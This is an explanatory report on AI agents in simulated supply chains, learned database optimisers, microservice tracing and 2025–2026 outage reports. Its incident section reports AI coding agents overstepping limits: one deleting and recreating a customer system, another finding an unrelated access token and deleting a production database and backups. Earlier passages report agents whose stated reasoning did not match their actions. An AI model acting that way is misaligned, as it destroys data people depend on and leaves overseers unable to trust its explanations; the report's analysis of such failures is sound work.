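An agent's stated reason can also be accurate and still fail to explain the result. Sonnet's retailer wrote on day 11 that the risk justified "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". It did roughly that, buying about one extra unit a day. The serious damage occurred at the importer. Sonnet's wholesaler had been ordering more than usual when the port closed, and it kept doing so. This drained the importer's stock when no more could arrive, and the importer's backlog tripled. No agent could have given this explanation, because none could see the others' stock.

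In Amar's games, Luna's retailer typically ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The agent was ordering in batches, although nothing in the game rewards this, and Amar identifies batching as the main source of the swings. A reason such as "current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand" explains any single zero but doesn't reveal the batching.

Sometimes an agent doesn't act on its reasoning. In one *Business Arena* run, DeepSeek V4 Pro was warned that it was trading without a permit and reasoned that it had to fix this. It never applied for the permit, repeated the offence elsewhere and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as its starting capital. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have expected the agent to fix the problem.

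None of these studies directly tested whether people could predict an agent's orders from its reasons. The closest evidence is a classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, in which 69 participants managed stock for a single firm. They scored 0.534 on a profit-based scale when they saw an agent's recommended order and reasoning before each decision, and 0.466 when they saw only a formula's recommendation. The agent alone scored 0.482. People helped most when the agent failed to notice that a delivery was lost. This suggests that seeing an agent's advice can help a person correct it, though the experiment didn't test the reasoning separately from the recommended number. When participants could only give the agent general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the agent alone.

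### What one run can explain

The log of a single run can at least partly explain what happened in that run. An engineer can see that the factory ordered 60 cases because the distributor had ordered 45, and trace the orders back to the retailer. But one log doesn't show whether the agents would do the same again, so it is a weak basis for predicting their behavior or choosing a repair. Even rewording the instructions can change the result. Long and colleagues cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% by stating the same goal more specifically, and *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) reports that changing the prompt's structure changed the recommendations for identical inventory problems.

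Data from many runs can reveal an ordering policy that isn't visible in a single run. Joo and colleagues used thousands of orders to estimate how each agent responded to its stock, its goods on order and the warning, much as Sterman did with his players. Sonnet's agents made up less than a tenth of a shortfall each day. They gave goods on order at most 27% of the weight they gave to stock, compared with 47% to 90% for the other three models and 34% for Sterman's players. This probably explains much of Sonnet's loss, but it appears in none of the reasons quoted above. Joo and colleagues recommend that companies run this test before letting an agent order by itself. However, the estimate describes average behaviour, so it can't explain why a particular run went wrong.

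The number of runs also affects how reliable a model's score is. Pan and colleagues calculate a reliability of 0.63 for one run of their simulated shop and 0.94 for the average of ten, where 1 would mean that chance plays no part. A company can't average out chance this way in real operation, because each month happens only once.

### Ordering rules that people can read

Scripted rules do not necessarily amplify orders less than agents do. In Amar's games without a fire, a standard base-stock rule had a bullwhip ratio of 5.8 at the retailer and 40.9 at the supplier, where Luna's ratio was 13.1. But an engineer can read the rule, see that its forecast gives the latest order a weight of 20%, lower that weight, and rerun the same demand to measure the effect. With Luna, a lower ratio on a second run might be due to chance. An even simpler rule, which orders exactly what the customer ordered,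 caused no amplification unless there was a fire.

A company can also use a model to write the rule. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol once for an ordering algorithm for a whole class of problems, then ran the code without the model. On 19 inventory problems in which customers don't wait for out-of-stock goods, the code's costs were on average 1.3% lower than those of the best published method tested on each problem. The code was readable and mainly used a known ordering policy with an added term for uncertain demand. Repeated requests produced algorithms of similar quality, except for networks with several levels of stock, which most resemble supply chains.

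Baek's problems specified exact costs and demand probabilities, and a fixed rule can't respond to a typhoon warning unless someone has designed it to. The simulations in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* support letting an agent override a formula's recommendations. On 1,320 single-firm problems, this combination scored 0.538, compared with 0.494 for the agent alone and 0.445 for the formula alone. The agent detected real changes in demand that the formula missed, but sometimes mistook random variation for a change. With this arrangement, a planner can at least compare the agent's orders with the formula's and examine only those that differ.

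## Measurements of databases and online services in use

Online services in use can have far more parts than the simulated supply chains, which had only four firms each. In December 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran its online services on about 18,500 microservices, with more than 12 million running copies. Microservices are separate programs that each do one job, such as storing photos or checking prices, and call others over the network when needed. Large internet companies build their sites and shops from them. At Meta, development teams control their own services, and the connections between services grow without central coordination.

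### Thousands of services and a few hubs

Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, studied 22 months of records showing which services Meta was running, and 6.5 million traces from a single day. A trace records the steps one request takes through a distributed system. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, analysed 14 days of data from 2022 that Alibaba published.

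| | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 18,500 | 64,751 |
| Running copies | over 12 million | 1.87 million |
| Services that call a typical (median) service | 4 | 2 |
| Services that call the most popular service | 14,084 | 13,030 |

These figures are four years old, and they depend on what counts as a service. About 60% of Meta's services were machine-learning models, because the platform that hosts them registers each one as a separate service. Excluding these models and one other unusual system, Meta had 7,400 services.

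Most services communicate with very few others. Only about 0.1% of the possible links between services existed at Meta, and about 0.01% at Alibaba. This fits Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems, in which a person can study one part at a time. Hubs are the exception, because an engineer who studies one part of the system still has to know about them. Meta's most popular service stores passwords and keys for thousands of others, and one Alibaba service helps to provide about half of all the functions that Winchester and colleagues identified.

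### Following one request

A typical request passes through few levels of services but may involve many calls. Huye and colleagues studied three kinds of request at Meta. When somebody opened the notifications tab in one of its apps, the median trace was four levels deep and contained 498 calls to 13 different services. The median depth for the other two kinds of request was two. The deepest trace had 19 levels, and the largest contained 253,877 calls.

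*Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern at Alibaba, where most requests involved few services and a minority involved very many. According to a blogger's notes on the paper (jiengup, 2023, *【文献精读】Characterizing-Microservice-Dependency-and-Performance-阿里巴巴微服务trace分析*), a depth of three is common, and 4% of requests go deeper than ten. More than 10% of requests involved over 40 different services.

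At Meta, between 72% and 82% of the services that called others each had one set of services that it called in more than half of its runs. So an engineer who knows a service's name and the function it is performing can often predict which services it will call next. The name is a poor predictor of how many calls the service will make, or whether it will make them one at a time or all at once.

The remaining cases are much harder to anticipate. Winchester and colleagues counted 79.7 million different combinations of calls in two weeks. Even among functions that nearly always followed one pattern, 15% of the exceptions had no calls in common with that pattern. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) found that the mix also shifts over time, and that each Alibaba service it examined had more than 45 patterns of calls on average. Test systems are a poor substitute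 for watching real ones, because those that researchers commonly use have between 8 and 68 services.

### A map that goes out of date

Over the 22 months, Meta's teams and platforms launched 180,000 services under new names and later retired about 90% of them. Most of this turnover came from the machine-learning platform. Among the more conventional services, 40% existed throughout the period and 8% lasted less than a week. At Alibaba, Winchester and colleagues counted 64 new services and 157 retired ones in two weeks.

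A map of every connection can mislead even before anyone launches a new service. One Alibaba service ranked 26th by number of callers over two weeks but 4,809th by average number of callers in a given minute, because many services used it occasionally but few at the same time. An engineer who relied on the two-week map would overestimate the service's importance at the moment of a fault.

### How much the records miss

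A trace requires each service to pass on an identifying number with the request, much as each depot scans a parcel's tracking number. If one service fails to do so, the later steps still run but are missing from the request's trace. Customers don't notice the gap, and ordinary tests still pass.

For one kind of request at Meta, the recording broke off at the third level in 80% of the call paths that reached it. This happened because Meta limits how much it records, some data was lost, and some services had no recording software. Most requests of that kind never went so deep, so the gaps mainly affect the complicated cases, where engineers are most likely to need help.

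Alibaba's public data also has gaps. *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) found that 35% of the traces from 2021 and 11% of those from 2022 lacked at least one call in the middle. Software that follows Alibaba's instructions ignores these gaps and produces traces of the wrong size and shape without warning. Huye and colleagues used information that the records contain twice to raise the share of traces they could rebuild from 58% to 84% for 2021, and from 86% to 99% for 2022. Winchester and colleagues argue that the missing data in the 2022 set follows a consistent pattern and so does not distort their comparisons between requests.

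The most recent measurements, from TikTok, are in *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a snapshot from July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services (59%) lost track of a request at least once. Engineers depend on the records that track requests because, as Dang and colleagues write, "no engineer has complete knowledge of every participating service and execution path". But a call with no visible origin isn't necessarily a fault. Of the 1,088 such calls that the team inspected, 53% were legitimate background work, such as scheduled maintenance, and 16% were parts of a customer's request that had lost their identifying number. Most of the rest came from mismatched settings or the way the monitoring software labels helper programs.

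A person typically needed 90 minutes to repair one such break, so TikTok built an AI agent to do it. The agent repeats the request, finds where the number disappears, changes the code, and then repeats the request to check the repair. The engineers who own the code review each change before release. Between April and August 2026, the share of calls with a break that needed repair fell from 20.1% to 8.6%, while the number of services observed grew by 13.7% to 2,587. Dang and colleagues also report a fall from 90% to 5% for 240 repaired calls, but this evidence is weaker because they chose calls whose breaks had later disappeared. The fleet-wide figures have no comparison group either, though new breaks had previously tended to accumulate faster than engineers could repair them.

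Even a perfect trace would miss some causes of slowdowns. Machines at Alibaba run 15 different services on average, and one service can slow another by using up the processor or memory they share. If neither service calls the other, no trace connects them.

### How a query optimiser chooses a plan

In two of the three kinds of request at Meta, most calls from services that make a variable number of calls went to databases. A trace usually shows a database call as one final step, but the database can carry it out in many ways.

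Suppose a planner wants last month's sales of every shampoo from one supplier. The database has to join two tables, one of products and one of sales, by matching the product numbers. A traditional query optimiser works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates how many products match. Its stored statistics show that 1% of a million products are shampoos and 1% come from this supplier. It typically treats the two facts as independent and calculates 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100.
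2. It draws up possible plans. A loop join looks up the sales of each matching product separately. A hash join reads the whole sales table once and matches the rows in memory.
3. It calculates a cost for each plan. If a lookup takes 5 milliseconds, 100 lookups take half a second. Suppose the hash join takes 8 seconds however many products match.
4. It picks the cheapest plan, which is the loop join.

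If this supplier makes all the shampoo and nothing else, though, 10,000 products match, and the loop join takes 50 seconds. The error came from the assumption of independence.

The number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of tables. Ten tables can be joined one after another in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If the optimiser can also choose among three joining methods at each of the nine steps, there are about 71 billion plans. Optimisers avoid checking every plan by finding the most efficient way to join each smaller group of tables and reusing it in larger plans. Ten tables form only 1,023 groups. Reusing these results saves time but doesn't correct bad estimates, which can multiply from one join to the next. If each of nine joins doubles the error, the final estimate is wrong by a factor of 512.

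All valid plans return the same answer. A bad choice costs time but doesn't change the sales figures.

### Letting a model guide the choice

Engineers can restrict an optimiser, for example by forbidding loop joins. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) shows why no single restriction suits every query. Forbidding loop joins made PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, three times as fast on one test query and almost 50 times slower on another.

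Their program, Bao, learns which set of restrictions to apply to each query. The ordinary optimiser draws up a plan under each of 48 sets. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao runs the plan with the shortest predicted time and records the actual time. After every 100 queries, it retrains the network on up to 2,000 recent queries. Training is partly random, so Bao sometimes runs plans it has little data on.

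On one rented cloud machine, Bao cut the time for 5,000 queries from over six hours to just over three, and the cost from $4.60 to $2.20. The slowest queries improved most. On another machine, 99% of queries finished in under 20 seconds, down from 130 seconds. The gains over a commercial database were much smaller, about 20% on the first machine. These were experiments, although one set of queries came from a real company.

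Earlier learned optimisers built plans from scratch and occasionally chose one 100 times slower than the ordinary optimiser's. Bao can only choose among plans that the ordinary optimiser produces under different restrictions. An engineer investigating a slow query can see which restriction Bao applied and write a rule against it, although Marcus and colleagues never needed to. Finding out why Bao chose that restriction is harder, because the choice depends on the weights of a neural network. Marcus and colleagues also tried replacing the network with a linear model or a random forest, but neither matched plain PostgreSQL.

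Retraining makes Bao harder to predict. A query that ran well on Monday may get a different plan on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed the query, the data or the code.

### When one tuning program changes another's data

An index speeds up searches, but the database has to update it whenever the data changes. Automatic indexing programs typically collect recent queries, estimate which new indexes would help most, build them, and compare query times before and after. They also remove indexes that queries don't use. Self-tuning programs go through a similar cycle with settings such as how much memory each query may use.

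Each of these programs learns from query times and also changes them. Suppose Bao has learned to forbid loop joins for the shampoo query, so that it takes 8 seconds instead of 50. A separate indexing program correctly calculates that a better index would cut each lookup from 5 milliseconds to 0.5, which would reduce the loop join to 5 seconds, so it builds the index. But if Bao continues to forbid loop joins, the query still takes 8 seconds and never uses the index, and the indexing program then deletes it. Both programs' decisions look sensible in their logs, but neither log records the missed improvement.

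Bao's random element makes this less likely, because a single trial of the loop join would show that it now takes 5 seconds. The indexing program would have to keep the index until Bao ran that trial.

Marcus and colleagues describe a real interaction of this kind within Bao. A plan that uses an index leaves it in fast memory, while a plan that reads a whole table leaves part of it there, so each choice affects how quickly the next query runs. They expect the effect to be short-lived in data analysis, where queries read so much that they soon replace whatever is in memory. But they tested Bao as the only learning component, so their results don't show how several would behave together.

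### What companies use and how they protect themselves

Companies have been slow to adopt learned optimisers. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) attributes this to the complexity of live systems, the need to explain and debug decisions, and the risk that a model will slow down queries that used to run well.

The same review describes narrower features in commercial use. One learns from repeated queries whether to treat facts as independent or correlated. In the shampoo example, it could raise the estimate from 100 products to 10,000 the next time the query ran. Another learns how many processors to use for a repeated query. An engineer can read what these features have learned, since it is just one assumption or one number per query.

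Microsoft added a learned component similar to Bao to SCOPE, its system for analysing very large datasets. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) reports that the component found better query plans for live workloads without causing too many slowdowns.

Even a few slowdowns may be too many for the person waiting. If a planner's dashboard loads only when 20 queries have finished, one very slow query delays the whole page, even if the other 19 have become faster. Researchers are still trying to reduce these slowdowns. *RELOAD* (2026) presents a learned optimiser that caused up to 2.4 times fewer of them than Bao in tests on PostgreSQL, but did not eliminate them.

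*From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) reports that commercial databases also store earlier plans and return to one when a new plan is slower. An operator can use this safeguard without knowing why the new plan was slow, but a person or program must detect the slowdown first. That can be difficult in the cloud, where repeated measurements of the same software sometimes differ by more than 100%. Engineers can detect slowdowns of 10% or less if they run the old and new versions on the same machines in random order. Meta monitors about 800,000 series of measurements for slowdowns caused by changes to code or settings.

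### AI agents as database users

AI agents use databases differently from people and ordinary programs. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model attempt each of 22 tasks twice. Each task required combining data from two databases. The model sent an average of 12.7 queries per attempt and got about half of the answers right. It tried to answer the whole question in only about one query in ten, and used the rest to explore what the tables contained or try out part of an answer. When the researchers added hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.4 queries per attempt.

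In another experiment, GPT-4o mini made 50 independent attempts at each question. Often fewer than 10% to 20% of the steps in the resulting plans were distinct, so a database could save a lot of work by computing each repeated step once. Both models are old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current agents. Companies still have a reason to tolerate the extra queries, because success rates rose by 14% to 70% when models could make more queries.

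An AI agent's exploratory searches make the query log a worse guide to what users want. An administrator who sees a dozen queries about shampoo can't easily tell which one produced the figure in a report. An automatic indexing program has the same problem, and might build indexes for the exploratory searches instead of the queries that matter to the business.

Liu and colleagues propose that agents attach a note to each query, explaining the query's purpose and how exact the answer has to be. Another AI agent inside the database would read the note and decide how much of the work to do. Accurate notes could also help administrators, but the ordering agents in the simulations didn't always act on their stated reasons. Letting the database return approximate answers also removes a useful protection, because a bad decision inside it could then change the result as well as the waiting time. A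 replenishment agent could order the wrong quantity because the database's agent had misjudged how precise the stock figure needed to be.

### Were the old optimisers any easier to understand?

Most administrators never understood hand-built database optimisers, which is a reply to some engineers' objection that learned components make databases harder to understand. Marcus and colleagues note that traditional optimisers contain decades of hand-written rules, and that explaining and debugging an optimiser's decisions is a substantial research subject. Few administrators could predict which of 71 billion plans PostgreSQL will choose, and its plans can change without warning when it updates its statistics.

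The reply seems right about prediction, but less so about explaining a slow query afterwards. With a traditional optimiser, a specialist can compare the estimated 100 products with the actual 10,000, find the assumption of independence and correct it. With Bao, the specialist can see the plan and the restriction but has no comparable assumption to check. This mainly affects the specialists who repair databases and the developers who build them. An administrator who only checked whether queries were fast or slow loses little, and may gain if fewer of them are very slow.

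The choice of intervention depends more on how the learned component is designed than on whether it learns. Operators can overrule Bao with a one-line rule, and they can return to a stored query plan regardless of what produced the new one. They have no remedy this simple when several learning programs keep changing one another's data, because the other programs remain trained on the effects of a decision even after operators reverse it.

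## Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

On 19 October 2025, two copies of an Amazon program changed the same records at the same time and caused an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. Reports on such failures show how engineers explain and repair a system while customers wait. Ordinary automation was at fault in several of the best-documented cases, and AI agents were involved in others.

### An old plan at Amazon

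Many of Amazon's cloud services and customers keep data in a database service called DynamoDB. Their programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the addresses of working machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) explains how software keeps these addresses up to date. A program called the planner monitors the machines that distribute traffic and regularly writes a new plan listing the machines each name should lead to. Three other programs, called enactors, run in separate zones. Each picks up the latest plan and applies it to one name after another. Amazon runs three so that updates continue if one fails.

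None of this automation was AI. The planner and the enactors followed fixed procedures, and they failed as follows:

1. An enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The planner went on producing newer plans.
3. A faster enactor applied one of the newer plans to every name. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
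4. At the same time, the slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the answer was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. All the addresses under that name disappeared, and no enactor could apply another plan.

The slow enactor acted on an outdated reading, just as the second ordering agent did with the shampoo. Amazon's engineers had partly guarded against this by running each update to a name as a transaction, so two enactors could not mix their changes. But the check on the plan's age took place long before the update. A formal model can expose this kind of fault. The fault can occur only with at least two enactors, so the spare copies Amazon ran to protect against a different kind of failure made it possible.

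The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced it to DynamoDB's DNS records, and they finished restoring the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. To do this, they needed to know only that the addresses were missing, not that there had been a race condition. AWS does not say when anyone worked out the full sequence of events.

### The collapse after the repair

Restoring DynamoDB set off another failure. Amazon rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers. A management program holds a "lease" on each server and must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage the leases gradually expired, and Amazon could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

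When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers at once. This took so long that leases timed out before it finished, which added more attempts to the queue. Like the metastable failures described earlier, the overload continued after its cause had gone. AWS acknowledges that it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for the situation. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program. By 5:28 a.m. the program held a lease on every server. Recovering the leases took about three hours, longer than the original DynamoDB failure.

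New virtual machines started before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment failed automatic health checks. The checking system repeatedly removed this equipment from service and put it back when the next check succeeded. This increased the load on the checking system, which then took whole zones out of use. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic response, and the healthy equipment returned to service. Amazon's services had mostly recovered by 2:20 p.m., but repairs to some customers' data-analysis systems took until the following morning.

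The engineers had mixed results on the four tests of understanding. They noticed the original failure at once and soon located it, but they did much worse at predicting how the repair would affect the rest of the system. AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition, and it is now adding tests of how the lease program recovers.

### A doubled file at Cloudflare

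Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, called features, that it uses to make this estimate. A database query writes a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the outage of 18 November that engineers changed a database permission at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of some tables they could already reach indirectly. The query that generated a file of features for Cloudflare's traffic software looked up the columns of a table by name but did not specify the database. After the change, it also returned duplicate columns from another database, which roughly doubled the size of the file. The traffic software accepted at most 200 features and crashed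 when a file exceeded that limit.

The machine-learning model worked as designed, but a conventional query caused it to receive a bad file. Nobody had checked such files as strictly as those that customers submit.

An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first customer errors at 11:28, but finding the cause took over two hours. Only part of the database had the new permission, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Engineers already knew of a recent series of large attacks and suspected another.

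They first focused on a storage service that was returning errors. At 13:05 they made it bypass the failing software, which reduced the damage half an hour before they were confident about the cause.

| | Amazon, 19–20 October | Cloudflare, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| First customer errors | 11:48 p.m. Pacific | 11:28 UTC |
| Engineers locate the fault | 12:38 a.m. (50 minutes later) | 13:37 (2 hours 9 minutes later) |
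| Main repair complete | 2:25 a.m. | 14:30 |
| Services back to normal | 2:20 p.m., with some exceptions | 17:06 |

Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software kept their sites up, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots would have turned away many real people. This kind of failure is harder to notice because the software still returns an answer.

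Cloudflare published its explanation within hours of ending the outage, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls it unusually detailed. But Cloudflare's figures don't explain how the number of features exceeded the limit of 200. The company says it was using about 60, and doubling that gives only about 120.

### Amazon's disputed incidents with AI tools

In December 2025, Amazon had an outage involving an AI agent, but the company and its critics disagree about whether the agent caused it. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* notes that this account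 came from four people familiar with the matter.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in setting up access permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its duration or address the claim that Kiro deleted the environment.

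According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for approval by default. The newspaper reported that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer, who did not need a colleague's approval. Amazon later made such approval mandatory.

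These accounts are compatible, since Kiro chose to delete the system and the permissions allowed it to. It would be more useful to know whether the engineers could have predicted the deletion. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but made that judgement afterwards.

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes two of these failures. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it reportedly lost 6.3 million. NDTV, citing Business Insider's reading of internal documents, reports that Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger the 2 March failure. The much larger failure on 5 March followed a change that bypassed the formal approval process, and had no reported connection to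 AI.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have contained an engineer's mistake. That seems too generous to the tool, since the mistake was to follow its advice. As with a lagging database replica, the engineer received an outdated answer, apparently without any sign of its age.

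Amazon's briefing note for a meeting on the failures had referred to "Gen-AI assisted changes" as part of a trend of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times' finding that someone deleted this reference before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding a cause, or it may have found the claim to be wrong. Amazon denies the newspaper's report that less senior engineers now need approval for changes made with AI.

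### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which customers depend on. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that a password or key did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete any volume. The agent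 deleted the database with one command in nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, rental companies using PocketOS had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters.

Railway later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company also keeps backups elsewhere and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. He also disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, saying that they existed but that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, PocketOS did not know what its token could do.

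A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion that a program requested directly had no undo period. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to those requests.

The danger existed without AI. In the support request *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), another customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website. So at least one Railway employee understood the weakness, but the company didn't remove it until after the PocketOS incident.

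Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question, when the outcome was already available to it. As with the ordering agents, a plausible reason may not describe what produced the action. The list does show that written rules failed to stop the agent.

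### Misunderstanding and excessive permission

One way to separate failures of understanding from excessive permissions is to ask whether narrower permissions would have prevented the incident.

| Incident | What people misunderstood | Would narrower permissions have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | How a delayed enactor and a clean-up could interact | No, because changing these records was the enactors' job |
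| Cloudflare, November 2025 | That a query depended on what its user was unable to see | No, because the trouble began when engineers made a permission more explicit |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Possibly what the agent would do | Yes |
| Amazon's shop, 2 March 2026 | That the advice came from an outdated page | Perhaps, if they had limited the effect of one engineer's change |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | What the token allowed, and what the agent would do with it | Yes |

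Excessive permission is usually the easier problem to solve. PocketOS could have kept its data by limiting the token to managing web addresses, even if nobody understood why the agent tried to delete a volume. Restricting permissions would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage. Someone had to realise that the check could become outdated, or design the system so that it couldn't.

The two problems also overlap, because people have to understand permissions too. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token allowed. An agent also makes an overlooked permission more dangerous. PocketOS's agent searched through unrelated files for a key during a routine job, which an employee who needed to change a web address would be unlikely to do.

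Both of the outages that narrower permissions would clearly have prevented involved a single AI agent with too much power. The failures caused by several components interacting, which most resemble the mathematical models and simulations, came from conventional software. These failures show that such interactions can defeat skilled engineers, but they are only indirect evidence about groups of AI agents.

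### Where supply chains appear

These cases involve supply chains mainly because failures in computer services disrupted them. After the October outage, GeekWire collected posts from people who said they worked in Amazon's warehouses. One described waiting ten hours in case the system came back. A customer reported that Amazon had cancelled a grocery order. The comments are anonymous, but they are consistent with Amazon running its delivery software on its own cloud.

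None of these incidents began with a program that orders goods. They include no duplicate order like the 160 bottles of shampoo, and no swing in orders caused by AI agents. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because they are easier to miss than outages. When a large website stops working, millions of people notice within minutes and demand an explanation. A warehouse with too much shampoo attracts no such attention, and its managers can easily blame the forecast. The surplus may also take weeks to appear, and by then nobody may think to compare the logs.

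### Engineers with different pictures of the system

Cloudflare's engineers understood many parts of their system accurately but still misread the whole. *STELLA*, a SNAFUcatchers report edited by the safety researcher David Woods, offers an explanation. It came out of a March 2017 meeting in New York, where about 20 people from several companies and universities reviewed incidents from their own workplaces. According to the report, engineers work through screens, logs and commands and never observe the running software directly, so each builds their own mental model of which parts exist and how they affect each other. These models are all incomplete, differ from person to person, and go out of date as the system changes.

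At Cloudflare, the people who changed the permission knew that users would now see more tables, but the query depended on an older assumption that users would see only one set. Both the change and the assumption made sense, and only someone who knew about both could have seen the fault. This is a failure of what Zhu and colleagues call collective understanding, because the company had the necessary knowledge but nobody connected it. During the outage, the recent attacks also made a wrong explanation seem likely to engineers.

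STELLA calls a weakness of this kind "dark debt". Ordinary technical debt is a shortcut that programmers know about and plan to correct later. Dark debt arises from interactions that nobody has recognised, so no one can plan its repair before it causes a failure.

The report also describes "strange loops", in which people need the broken system to repair it. Amazon's engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers could not open support cases about the outage. At Cloudflare, most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Software that collects extra information about errors also used so much processing power that it slowed the network.

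STELLA reports a discussion among a small group of experts, and nobody at the workshop measured how much people's mental models differed. Its account fits the Cloudflare outage well. That account would be harder to test on the Amazon outage, because AWS describes what the programs did but says almost nothing about what the engineers believed.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more pessimistic explanation for failures like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by two properties:

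- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand.
- **Tight coupling** means that one step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and little time to step in.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since most surprises don't need an immediate response. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact fairly predictably. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have serious accidents from time to time. He called these accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He also warned that safety devices and spare parts create new interactions.

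The DynamoDB outage fits this theory closely. It required an unusual delay, a fast enactor and a clean-up within a short period, and the addresses disappeared as soon as the plan was deleted. Amazon had added the extra enactors for safety, and another safety measure, the automatic response to failed health checks, removed healthy equipment. A study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, summarised in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), found the same pattern. Automated systems sometimes hid the faults of other automated systems, and automatic remedies sometimes made it harder for pilots to diagnose the problem.

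Perrow's critics deny that such accidents are inevitable. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem both complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup and a habit of letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency. The political scientist Scott Sagan then examined American nuclear weapons, another system with a good record, and found a long series of close calls, which supports Perrow's view. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that complexity and tight coupling are too vague to measure and that ordinary bad management explains most major accidents, even Three Mile Island.

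Cloudflare's outage gives Hopkins some support. A simple check on the file's size would have prevented the outage, and Cloudflare's engineers didn't need a new theory to see that afterwards. Perrow could reply that removing one path to failure leaves the others, but that reply fits every accident equally well. To test his theory, somebody would have to classify many systems in advance and then compare how often they fail.

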